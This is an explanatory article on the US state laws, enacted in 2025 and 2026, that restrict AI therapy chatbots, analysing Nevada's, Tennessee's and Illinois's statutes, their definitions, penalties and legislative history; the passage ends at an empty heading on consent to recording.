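# The seven US state laws against AI therapy chatbots

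## How US states license therapy, and how seven of them came to restrict AI therapy

An AI therapy chatbot is a conversational AI product that a company builds or markets to treat or relieve mental health problems. Between June 2025 and June 2026, seven US states enacted laws that news outlets commonly describe as bans on such products: Nevada, Illinois, Tennessee, Maine, Colorado, Vermont and Rhode Island. The description fits some of the laws better than others. Several forbid companies to offer therapy unless a qualified human provides it, while Tennessee's forbids only claiming that an AI system is a mental health professional. Most of the seven also restrict what human therapists may use AI for.

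### Therapy chatbots and their neighbours

Two other kinds of chatbot often come up in the debate. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is not offered as therapy, though many people use it that way. A companion chatbot is meant to provide an ongoing social or emotional relationship with the user. Rhode Island passed a separate law on companion chatbots in 2026. In *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, the lawyers Grady, LaMaster and Hopkins (2026) explain that the law covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Such a system remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

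Therapy apps, companions and general chatbots such as ChatGPT differ more in their design and marketing than in their conversation. Someone who types that they can't sleep for worry may get much the same reply from all three. Some products are also hard to classify. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist", which presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening and reassures users who say they are anxious. It could be considered a therapy service, a companion or role-play. Fortune (2025) called AI's use in mental health care "varied and hard to define, let alone write laws around".

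Legislators have mostly regulated companion chatbots through separate laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had passed one by September 2026. These laws typically leave the product on the market but require it to disclose that it is an AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. Many also forbid it to present itself as a licensed professional, which makes "therapy" laws harder to count.

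### How many people confide in chatbots

The polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though the survey could not establish which caused which. The 33% figure covers all 16 countries, not the United States alone. Young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom showed the least interest in AI overall, and nearly half of them had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

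The closest figure for American adults comes from 2026 polling by the Pew Research Center, which O'Sullivan (2026) summarises in *AI as a secret confidant*. It found that 49% of respondents use chatbots, 10% of all adults (more than 25 million people) use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for company. Among adults under 30, 20% use them for emotional support or advice.

Neither survey specifically measured the use of therapy products. "Advice" in the Gallup study could concern homework or a haircut, and Pew's "emotional support" includes much that no therapist would call treatment. Much of the use that Pew recorded probably takes place on general-purpose chatbots, because many more people have them. A law that removed every AI therapy chatbot from a state might therefore leave most of this behaviour unchanged.

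### What a therapy licence does

In the United States, the states, not the federal government, decide who may practise therapy. Each state has licensing boards, usually one for each profession or group of professions. Tennessee, for example, has a board of examiners in psychology and a separate board for social workers. The Tennessee Department of Health's *2026 Legislative Wrap* (2026) records that the legislature has just extended both boards to June 2031. Colorado regulates psychologists, social workers, marriage and family therapists, professional counsellors and addiction counsellors under a single statute.

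Licensing requirements vary by state and profession. A counsellor or clinical social worker typically has to earn a master's degree, complete a couple of years of supervised practice and pass an exam, while a psychologist usually needs a doctorate. Once licensed, therapists must keep what clients tell them confidential, with limited exceptions, and must keep up their training. In 2026, for example, Tennessee added psychologists to the professions that must take board-approved suicide training every four years.

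Anyone can complain to the board about a therapist. The board can then investigate and, if it finds a violation, reprimand the therapist, attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it. A therapist who loses the licence generally loses the right to practise in that state. Other provisions cover people who never had a licence, commonly by making it an offence to practise without one or to use a protected title such as "psychologist".

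A chatbot has no degree, no supervised hours and no licence that a board could suspend. The company that runs it isn't a licensee either, so the ordinary disciplinary process applies to neither. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* describes AI systems as doing work traditionally reserved for licensed professionals, sometimes without the oversight that comes with a licence. An article on the Ohio House website mentions a Virginia bill to stop therapy bots from obtaining a licence.

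Quartz (2026) reports that Texas and Pennsylvania have pursued chatbot companies under existing law, using decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules. But a prosecutor who relies on an unlicensed-practice statute may first have to persuade a court that software can "practise" anything, or that its maker practises through it, a point that a new law can settle in advance.

Sponsors of the new laws tend to argue that the laws protect users. Representative Gretchen Rydin, who sponsored Colorado's, said that patients were mistaking chatbots for legitimate therapy, according to the Colorado House Democrats' *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* (2026). Pluribus News' *Can a chatbot be your therapist?* notes that advocates of chatbot therapy point to the shortage of mental health providers and object that licensing protects people who get a therapist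 but does nothing for those who can't find one.

### Service bans, claims bans and clinician limits

The seven laws use three main kinds of rule, in different combinations.

A **service ban** forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a qualified person provides it. Under the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), no individual or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services", expressly including those delivered through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Rhode Island took this wording almost unchanged from Illinois. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that the Illinois version reaches beyond AI, since it also bars unlicensed humans from offering therapy. A disclaimer does not cure a violation, because the test is who conducts the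 therapy, not what the user believes. The ban covers only what the law defines as therapy, which in Rhode Island means services provided to diagnose or treat a person's mental or behavioural health, so companies have a strong reason to describe their apps as something else.

A **claims ban** forbids saying or implying that an AI is a therapist or provides therapy. Tennessee's law, the plainest example, bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) is more detailed and covers an AI system's advertising, interface and outputs. A company could therefore breach it if its chatbot told a user that it was a licensed counsellor, even if the company's advertising complied. The act also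 prohibits suggesting that a user's data is protected by the kind of confidentiality a therapist owes a client.

A **clinician limit** is a rule on what a human therapist may use AI for. The central term in these rules is therapeutic communication, which is roughly interaction with a client meant to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern. In Colorado, a therapist may let an AI system conduct therapeutic communication only while the therapist, client and system are all interacting in real time. Reading the transcript afterwards is not enough. Illinois also stops therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, according to DLA Piper. The laws allow AI to be used for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. Some also allow it for supplementary support, such as preparing therapy notes, under conditions that can include the client's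 written consent.

An app might hold nightly conversations meant to treat depression, with no clinician involved, and display a notice on every screen that it is not a therapist and does not provide therapy. A service ban prohibits the app if the conversations meet the state's definition of therapy. A claims ban may well allow it, provided that the marketing and the chatbot's own replies are consistent with the notice. A clinician limit does not apply to the company, though it could stop a psychologist from handing part of a client's treatment over to the app. It is also the only one of the three rules that covers a psychologist who uses AI to transcribe sessions.

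Enforcement also differs. Licensing boards enforce the limits on clinicians. In Colorado, the relevant board may discipline a therapist who breaks the act, according to the official bill page, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Rules aimed at companies need another enforcer. Colorado treats a violation of its claims ban as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, which is business conduct forbidden by the state's consumer protection law. The fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) assumes that the attorney general will handle most such cases.

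### The seven laws and their dates

Teenagers' deaths made the issue urgent. Stateline's *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* reports that the parents of two boys who had died testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Sewell Setzer III died at 14 after becoming obsessed with a chatbot, and Adam Raine died at 16 after months of talking to ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies that same month. Nevada and Illinois had already acted by then, so the hearing could have influenced only the five laws of 2026. Neither boy's case centred on a product sold as therapy.

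| State | Bill | Signed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | AB 406 | 5 June 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois | HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Tennessee | SB 1580 | 1 April 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | LD 2082 | 13 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | HB26-1195 | 3 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Vermont | H.816 | 17 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
| Rhode Island | S 2197 | 22 June 2026 | 22 June 2026 |

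Rhode Island's therapy law provides that it takes effect "upon passage", and Grady and colleagues give the effective date as 22 June 2026. The trade publication Becker's Behavioral Health, in *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), gives 1 January 2027, which is the effective date of the state's companion chatbot law, S 2195. The mix-up probably arose because the two bills had the same sponsors and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) announced them together.

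Maine's effective date is the least well supported in the table, since its only source is Becker's Behavioral Health. The signing date has better support because Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), dated 20 April, lists Maine's law among those enacted the week before.

### Where the count of seven comes from

Becker's Hospital Review published *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) on 10 November 2026. Its sister publication, Becker's Behavioral Health, had listed the same seven states in July, five with new laws and two, Illinois and Nevada, with laws from the year before. The July article credited a mid-year report on state AI legislation by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group. Both articles therefore probably rely on one organisation's list rather than two independent counts.

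Other lists differ, mostly because their compilers were counting other things. In April 2026, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, included Nevada, Illinois, Tennessee, Utah and Idaho on its map of therapy chatbot laws. Utah regulates mental health chatbots but doesn't ban them, since it allows them to operate if they disclose that they are AI. Idaho is harder to classify. Like Tennessee, it forbids chatbots to represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals, and that prohibition is the reason Tennessee is among the seven. But Idaho also appears on the list of companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compiled, and a compiler who classifies its law that way will leave it off a list of therapy laws.

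The count also depends on the method. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a tracker published by an app company in October, included only statutes that its author could read in an official text. It counted six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Quartz also wrote about six states in July, but two of them, Texas and Pennsylvania, had passed no AI therapy law, and it described only the Illinois and Nevada laws as outright bans. Broader definitions give much higher counts. A review led by the psychiatrist John Shumate, which Stateline describes, found that 11 states had enacted 20 laws directly related to AI and mental health by May 2025, before Nevada's governor had signed that state's law.

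A strict count could also be lower than seven, because neither Tennessee's law nor Colorado's contains a service ban. A company that is careful about its claims may be able to keep offering its chatbot in both states. Missouri, which is not among Ruder's seven, may also belong on the list. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reported that Missouri's legislature had sent its governor a bill, SB 1019, that included a ban on AI therapy chatbots.

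## Nevada and Tennessee: laws on what an AI product may claim or be built to do

Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, the oldest of the seven laws, restricts both what a company says about its AI and what it designs the AI to do. Tennessee's Senate Bill 1580, which followed ten months later, restricts only what the company says. Neither law adopts Illinois's rule that only a licensed professional may conduct therapy.

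### What a company may say in Nevada

Section 7 of the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) applies to any "artificial intelligence provider", meaning a person or company that operates or provides an AI system. A provider may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, or that a user can get such care by talking to a feature that simulates human conversation. It also may not state or imply that the system, or any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" of it, is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist, doctor or anything else that people commonly call a provider of such care.

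A disclaimer does not necessarily keep a company within the law. A company that tells customers its app can treat their panic disorder breaks the first rule, even if it complies with the third by saying the app is not a therapist. Introducing a cartoon character as "your counsellor" breaks the third rule, whatever the terms of service say.

The act defines professional care as services that licensed providers typically supply and that relate to the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illness or of emotional or behavioural disorders. Because the definition includes prevention, a company that promises to keep everyday stress from turning into depression may be making a forbidden claim even if it never mentions treatment.

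Section 7 makes a company liable for any forbidden statement it makes itself, but for a chatbot's statement only if the company "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to make it. An operator may therefore not be liable if its general-purpose chatbot tells someone, unprompted, that it is a trained counsellor. After a hundred complaints, the operator would struggle to deny knowing about the problem, but it might still argue that failing to fix a behaviour is different from causing it. If the platform named the "Psychologist" chatbot character that CalMatters described, it has probably broken the third rule, but if a user chose the name, the state would have to show that the platform knowingly caused the claim.

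### What "specifically programmed" covers

The second subsection of section 7 prohibits a provider from making available to anyone in Nevada an AI system "specifically programmed to provide a service or experience to a user" that would amount to practising professional mental health care if a human provided it. It makes no exception for a product that a clinician supervises or that a federal regulator has cleared.

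Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in WSGR Data Advisor (2025), point out that Nevada already made it unlawful to practise a mental health profession without a licence, and that using AI creates no exception. AB 406 compares the AI with a human, so the state no longer has to prove that a machine practised psychology, only that a person doing the same thing would have been practising it. Someone who questions a stranger about sleep and appetite, concludes that the stranger is depressed and sets weekly exercises to treat the depression would probably meet that description, but a friend who listens for an hour would not.

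"Specifically programmed" is harder to interpret. AB 406 defines neither word, so any account of what the phrase covers is an interpretation, and a court could disagree with it.

Many companies will probably rent access to a general AI model and write hidden instructions for it, known as a system prompt. The prompt might tell the model to act as a cognitive behavioural therapist, assess each user's symptoms and work through a course of treatment. Such a company has not trained a model and may have written very little code, so it could argue that it has instructed the system rather than programmed it.

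That argument looks weak. The act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which is broad enough to cover the finished app, including its prompt. The rules on statements use the verb "program" for getting a system to say something, and a written instruction is an ordinary way to do that with a modern chatbot. It would be odd for the same verb to exclude written instructions one subsection later. If prompts didn't count, a company could also escape the ban by building on someone else's model. The better reading is that a general model with a therapy prompt is a system specifically programmed to provide therapy.

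The firm that supplied the underlying model is in a different position because, although it also "provides" an AI system, that system is a general tool. The ban depends on what the system is programmed for, even if the firm knows that a customer runs a therapy app, and the act has no separate offence of helping someone else break it.

A general-purpose chatbot that answers well on depression is probably also lawful. Almost any current chatbot can discuss depression, and if that were enough to break the law, the word "specifically" would have no effect. In PBS's *Does AI technology help or hurt mental health treatment*, a supporter says the bill "does not seek to stop AI chat bots as a whole", a remark that doesn't bind a court but fits the wording. A user who types "be my therapist" into such a chatbot also doesn't turn its operator into the programmer of a therapy service.

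The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a developer pays clinicians to write good replies to people who describe depression, then trains its general chatbot on those replies until it guides such users through recognised treatment exercises. The chatbot as a whole is still general, but the developer has specifically programmed one part of its behaviour to resemble a therapist's work. Whether that breaks the law depends on whether "specifically" refers to the purpose of the whole system or to any one function.

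The text gives some support to the first answer. The rules on statements mention features and components, while the ban on products mentions only the system, so legislators knew how to refer to parts of a product. But if only the whole system's purpose matters, a company could avoid the ban by putting a "therapy mode" inside a general assistant. A court that disliked that result might treat the therapy mode as a system in its own right. The court would find it harder to treat the clinicians' replies that way, because they have no name or button of their own and are mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

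Under the stricter reading, a developer that tries to help depressed users runs a greater legal risk than one that doesn't. But training a chatbot to recognise a suicidal user and give out a crisis line's number is unlikely to count as therapy, since teachers and bartenders can do the same without a licence. Training it to treat the user's depression is more likely to count.

Popular summaries tend to omit the limiting phrase. In *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*, a fact brief for The Nevada Independent, Adams (2025) answers "Yes" and describes the law as prohibiting AI providers from creating a system that would simulate a professional. A general chatbot can simulate a therapist whenever someone asks it to, so that wording would cover far more than the statute does. The statute also restricts making a system available to people in Nevada rather than creating one, so a Las Vegas company that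 builds one solely for customers elsewhere doesn't appear to break it.

### The self-help exception and the penalty

Section 7 has a self-help exception that appears to cover wellness apps. It protects advertisements, statements and representations about products "meant to provide advice and guidance for self-help", as long as the product does not purport to offer professional care.

The self-help exception protects what a company says about such a product but does not mention offering or operating one. The next exception, for tools that help clinicians with administration, does protect "offering or operating" an AI system, so the difference may be deliberate. Read literally, the self-help exception relaxes the rules on statements but not the ban on products. A company could lawfully advertise a chatbot as self-help for anxiety and still break the law by making it available, if it had specifically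 programmed the chatbot to do what a therapist does.

A court might resist that result, because a right to advertise a product is of little use if nobody may supply it. It could instead decide that true self-help, such as a breathing exercise or a mood diary, would not be professional care even if a person provided it. The exception and the ban would then rarely apply to the same product. Neither reading would do much to protect an app that takes a user through a structured course of treatment for depression.

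Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000. The state's Division of Public and Behavioral Health may investigate and sue to recover the penalty, which goes to the State General Fund. Section 7 does not give users a right to sue. It also does not specify whether a violation is one app, one advertisement or one conversation, which could greatly change the total penalty for a company with thousands of customers. The same penalty applies to people who present themselves as qualified to provide mental health care without a valid credential, for instance by using the title "therapist".

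The Division must also publish advice for the public, including recommended practices for people who use AI while seeking relief from a mental health condition. Legislators evidently expected Nevadans to keep using chatbots for this purpose after the law took effect on 1 July 2025.

### Schools and therapists

Section 2 bars public schools, including charter schools, from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Staff may use it for administrative support such as scheduling and keeping records.

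These employees may eventually be able to do more with AI, because Section 2 orders the state Department of Education to write a policy on how they may use it when they counsel pupils or give them therapy or similar care. The policy must include a method for checking how accurate and effective the AI is. The section sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for a school that breaks the rule.

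Section 8 sets a tighter limit for therapists outside schools, who may not use AI "in connection with" the professional care they give patients directly. The rule covers psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers, psychiatric nurses with a master's degree, marriage and family therapists, clinical professional counsellors, addiction counsellors, and trainees in those professions. They may use AI for administrative support: managing appointments, billing, records and operational data, and organising session notes. For billing and session notes, they must independently check the accuracy of what the AI produces. Breaking section 8 is unprofessional conduct, for which the licensing board may discipline the therapist.

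Although the bill began as a measure to protect pupils, Section 8 makes an exception where the Department of Education's policy applies. If the Department permitted it, a school psychologist could therefore use AI in a counselling session, even though the law forbids this for psychologists in private practice.

The phrase "in connection with" could cover a lot. A psychologist who tells a client to talk to a chatbot between appointments, and then discusses the transcript, may well be using AI in connection with direct care. *AI regulation in Nevada*, guidance from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, reads the section more permissively in some places than in others. It advises members not to use or endorse platforms marketed as AI therapists, but says the law does not stop them using AI tools to assist with therapy, assessment and diagnosis. Elsewhere it limits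 members' use of AI to administrative and research purposes, which it says include drafting therapy notes and "idea generation".

Drafting notes fits the statute reasonably well, because the list of administrative tasks is expressly open-ended and already includes managing session notes. Generating ideas is more doubtful, because a social worker who asks a chatbot how to approach tomorrow's session with a particular client is doing something closer to clinical work than to administrative work. NASW-NV's guidance doesn't bind the licensing boards, so a cautious therapist would not rely on it to justify using AI this way. NASW-NV also urges members to get a client's informed consent before an AI tool listens to a session or writes it up, though AB 406 doesn't require consent.

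### How the Nevada bill changed

Assemblymembers Jovan Jackson and Nadeem introduced AB 406 on 11 March 2025. As first printed by the Nevada Legislature, the bill was largely about pupils' mental health, and much of it had nothing to do with AI. The ban on AI in public schools was in section 2, and the rules for AI companies and therapists were in sections 7 and 8, near the end.

| Subject | As introduced | As enacted |
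|---|---|---|
| Pupils' mental health | Assemblies every three months; approved absences for bereavement, bullying and mental health | Removed |
| AI in public schools | Ban with no exceptions | Ban, with exceptions for administrative support and for use under a state policy |
| Faith-based counselling by clergy | Exempt from section 7 | No exemption |
| AI provider | Anyone who "owns, operates or controls" a system | Anyone who "operates or provides" a system |
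| AI system | Technology that "can simulate human intelligence" | A system that infers from inputs how to generate outputs |
| Therapist's duty to check AI output | All administrative uses | Billing and session notes |

The Assembly amended the bill on 21 April. The title of the amended version, the Nevada Legislature's first reprint, no longer mentions assemblies or absences. It doesn't mention the Department of Education's policy either, so the Senate probably added the policy in its amendment of 19 May. Open States' *AB 406* (2025) records votes of 42–0 in the Assembly on 22 April and 20–1 in the Senate on 21 May. The Assembly accepted the Senate's changes on 29 May, and Governor Joe Lombardo signed the bill on 5 June.

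The first and last versions of the bill use identical wording for the three forbidden statements, the ban on "specifically programmed" systems and the $15,000 penalty. Legislators rewrote the definition of an AI system and replaced the definition of an AI provider, but they never defined "specifically programmed", the phrase on which the product ban depends.

The social workers' association, NASW-NV, says that it helped draft the bill and worked with lawmakers throughout. Minutes from the Nevada Legislature list its executive director, Kyle Hillman, and its lobbyist, Tessyn Opferman, as present at the Senate Education Committee's hearing on 7 May, and FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, lists an amendment that Opferman proposed that day. The committee's chair, Senator Angela Taylor, was less sure about the bill. According to the Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights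 regulation based on fear*, which criticises the law, she worried aloud that AI might offer something valuable long before legislators returned to the subject in two years.

NASW-NV supports the law on grounds of accountability. It argues that platforms had "flooded the market" with what they called therapy, without credentials or oversight, and that therapy is "a professional relationship, not a product". Its announcement includes no figures on how many Nevadans these platforms had harmed. NASW-NV calls the law a "profession-led victory", and its members have a stake in it because they do the work that the law reserves for humans. But the accountability argument doesn't depend on figures, since no licensing board oversees an app.

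### Tennessee's rule on advertising

Tennessee's SB 1580 is less than a page long. Under its one operative sentence, quoted in an analysis on the legal site LexBlog (2026), a person who "develops or deploys" an AI system "shall not advertise or represent to the public" that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional". Governor Bill Lee signed the bill on 1 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

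That sentence doesn't address what the system does. The app from the previous section holds nightly conversations to treat depression with no clinician involved. A company that offers it in Nevada breaks the law even if it never advertises. In Tennessee, a company can offer the same app as long as it doesn't tell the public that the app is a mental health professional or can act as one. SB 1580 doesn't limit clinicians either. Its sponsor, Senator Page Walley, told a committee that qualified professionals could still use AI.

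Walley also said the bill was meant to make clear that only humans can act as qualified mental health professionals. But the text only forbids companies to claim that AI can do the job; it doesn't forbid using AI to attempt it. The lawyers at Healthcare Law Insights likewise write that SB 1580 "does not ban AI from mental health space". The list of seven states therefore overstates the law considerably by calling it a ban on AI therapy chatbots.

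Even as a rule on claims, Tennessee's law is narrower than Nevada's. Tennessee already defined a "qualified mental health professional" as a person who holds any licence their profession requires and belongs to one of several named groups, such as psychiatrists, certain psychologists and social workers, professional counsellors, and marital and family therapists. An advertisement for "your licensed AI counsellor" plainly breaks the rule. "Your AI therapist" probably does too, though a company could reply that "therapist" alone isn't on the list. "Clinically shown to reduce anxiety" may well be lawful in Tennessee because it describes an effect rather than a professional. In Nevada, it would be much closer to a forbidden claim that the system can provide professional care.

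It is also unclear whether the Tennessee rule covers what a chatbot says about itself, which Nevada's law addresses expressly. The Tennessee Department of Health lists SB 1580, now Public Chapter 647, with a description of the bill as introduced, which refers to a system "that advertises or represents to the public" its own qualifications. But the sentence LexBlog quotes puts the duty on the person who develops or deploys the system. A company that scripts its chatbot to introduce itself to every user as a psychologist has arguably made a representation to the public, but the case is weaker for a single stray remark in a private conversation.

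During the committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson objected to the words "develops or deploys", which he thought could make the developer of an AI system liable independently of the business using it. He also argued that the language could stifle innovation. His first concern has some basis, since the rule applies to both the developer and the business. But each breaks it only by making the forbidden claim, so a developer that sells a general model without describing it as a clinician is unlikely to be liable for a customer's claims. The Senate passed the bill on 9 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1580* (2026).

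### Who can sue in Tennessee

SB 1580 treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act of 1977, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. Nevada's maximum is $15,000. The Tennessee consumer act's usual maximum is $1,000, according to LegalFix's *Section 47-18-108*. Under that act, the penalty goes to the state, not the user.

Users can sue under Tennessee's law, which they can't do under section 7 of Nevada's act. The official bill summary, as quoted by LexBlog, lists private rights of action and damages among the remedies. Justia's *§ 47-18-109. Private Right of Action* (2020) gives the consumer act's conditions for suing. A person who has suffered "an ascertainable loss of money or property" because of the deceptive practice can recover actual damages. A court may triple them if the violation was wilful or knowing, but may not add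 punitive damages. Nobody may bring a class action for damages. The history in Counsel Stack's *Tennessee § 47-18-109* (2026) shows no amendment after 2019, so these conditions probably still apply.

Most users could claim only small sums. Someone who paid $60 for an app because its maker advertised it as a licensed counsellor could claim the $60, or $180 if the company did so knowingly. Someone who became more depressed after using a free chatbot may have no claim for damages, because distress is not a loss of money or property. The cost of later treatment might count as such a loss if the user could show that the advertising caused it. The court may order the company to pay the user's legal fees, which makes a small claim more practical to bring.

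An injunction is easier to seek. Anyone "affected by a violation" may ask a court to declare the practice unlawful and stop it, even without a financial loss. They can't do this once the attorney general has started a case.

Tennessee's legislators considered stricter bills in the same session. House Bill 1455, which Healthcare Law Insights contrasts with SB 1580, would have made it a Class A felony to train AI to act as a licensed mental health professional, and would have let injured people claim damages for emotional distress or a fixed $150,000. A second bill, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, would originally have kept minors from using any companion chatbot capable of offering them therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision. By April 2026, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* (2026), an amendment had turned it into a bill for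 a state advisory commission to study possible AI regulation.

Other Tennessee law still applies to a chatbot that makes no claims. A 2019 statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces in part, provides that a person needs a licence to treat a mental health disorder competently. But the statute refers to "a person", and SB 1580, unlike Nevada's law, does not compare a machine with a human doing the same work. So a Tennessee court would have to decide whether the company behind a chatbot is treating anyone.

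## Illinois: therapy only from a licensed person

Illinois's law reserves therapy itself for licensed professionals, unlike the laws in Nevada and Tennessee. Governor JB Pritzker signed House Bill 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (WOPR), on 1 August 2025, and it took effect the same day. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-IL, 2025) says the name refers to the supercomputer in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

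### The service ban and the word "improve"

Section 20(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars any "individual, corporation, or entity" from providing, advertising or otherwise offering therapy to the public in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy offered through "Internet-based artificial intelligence", but it would probably cover a chatbot company even without those words. Representative Bob Morgan's original bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), didn't mention AI in the sentence containing the ban.

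A company can't comply by hiring a psychologist to supervise its chatbot, because the chatbot would still be conducting the therapy. An app that holds nightly conversations to treat depression is therefore unlawful in Illinois even if the company employs a clinician. The Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots* describes the law as forbidding AI therapy "without the involvement of a licensed professional", which makes it sound more lenient than it is.

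The act defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The first two verbs describe clinical work, but "improve" could cover almost anything people do to feel better. A sleep coach and someone who runs a paid walking group for lonely pensioners both try to improve their clients' mental health. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, told legislators that the word was "overly broad" and that the mental health professions don't define therapy so widely.

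A court would probably hesitate to fine the organiser of a walking group. It could cite the act's stated purpose of protecting people "seeking therapy or psychotherapy services" and read "improve" as covering only services that resemble clinical care. But "improve" must cover more than "diagnose" and "treat" already do, and the act doesn't specify how much more.

The definition also depends on the service's purpose. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't obviously become a therapy service when a user confides in it, since its operator supplies it for many purposes, but advertising could change that. The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* that the act doesn't define "provide", "advertise" or "offer". It warns that promising Illinois users "24/7 emotional support" or "personalized coping advice" may count as offering AI therapy.

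The ban also applies to unlicensed people. NASW-IL tells its members that someone who loses a licence can't keep providing therapy under another title, and that an app described as "just a coach" falls under the act if it provides what the act defines as therapy.

### Clergy, peers and self-help

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and some self-help materials. A chatbot is unlikely to qualify for the first two exemptions. Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, and they must not present it as clinical care. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use.

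Software companies must therefore rely on the exception for "self-help materials and educational resources", which must be publicly available and not purport to offer therapy. A recorded meditation or a digital workbook fits easily. In *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, Morgan promised that residents would keep access to "relaxation and calming apps". A chatbot that composes a new reply to every message is harder to describe as "materials", although a company could argue that it is an interactive workbook.

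Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wondered in the Daily Herald whether companies could comply just by adding disclaimers. A disclaimer helps show that a product doesn't purport to offer therapy, but the exception also requires the product to be self-help material. The department's secretary, Mario Treto Jr., declined to discuss examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

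Under NASW-IL's simpler test for companies, meditations and mood trackers are exempt if they don't simulate a therapeutic relationship, while chatbots that offer diagnosis, advice or emotional support are covered. The statute differs slightly, because it mentions emotional support only when defining therapeutic communication, a term it uses to restrict therapists, not companies. The department could still use the word "improve" to apply the law to many of these chatbots, but it would have to show that the company provided the service for that purpose.

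### What therapists may hand to AI

Section 20(b) lists four things that a licensed professional may not let AI do:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- engage in therapeutic communication with clients
- produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states.

Only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans makes an exception for work that the therapist has reviewed. *It's a law* (Miller, 2025) reproduces a Mashable summary that appears to extend this exception to talking with clients. The statute doesn't, so a therapist who uses a chatbot to talk with clients breaks the law even if they read every message it sends.

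Therapists who avoid those four activities must still comply with section 15, which limits their use of AI to administrative or supplementary support and requires them to keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

| Category | Meaning | Examples in the act | May AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Tasks that help a professional deliver therapy and don't involve communication | Appointments and reminders; billing and insurance claims; drafting messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice | Yes |
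| Supplementary support | Other tasks that help a professional deliver therapy and don't involve therapeutic communication | Client records, including therapy notes; analysis of anonymised data to track progress or spot trends, with a professional's review; finding outside resources or referrals | Yes, but recorded or transcribed sessions require written consent |
| Therapeutic communication | Spoken, non-verbal or written interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address mental, emotional or behavioural concerns | Exploring a client's thoughts and feelings; giving guidance or interventions; offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress; setting goals or treatment plans with a client; giving behavioural feedback | No |

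The definition of administrative support excludes tasks that involve communication, yet its examples include reminders and messages to clients. Morgan's original bill had a single category for all support and excluded only *therapeutic* communication. A House committee later split the category in two, and the new administrative definition omitted the word "therapeutic." Therapists can presumably rely on the examples, since they are explicit.

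An AI receptionist that rebooks appointments by phone should therefore be lawful. But if a client calls to cancel because she can't get out of bed, a kind reply from the software might count as therapeutic communication, because the act's examples include "reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress". The clinic could argue that the reply was intended only to be polite, and that the definition requires an intention to address a mental health concern. Having the software pass such calls to a person would be safer.

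### Consent to recording

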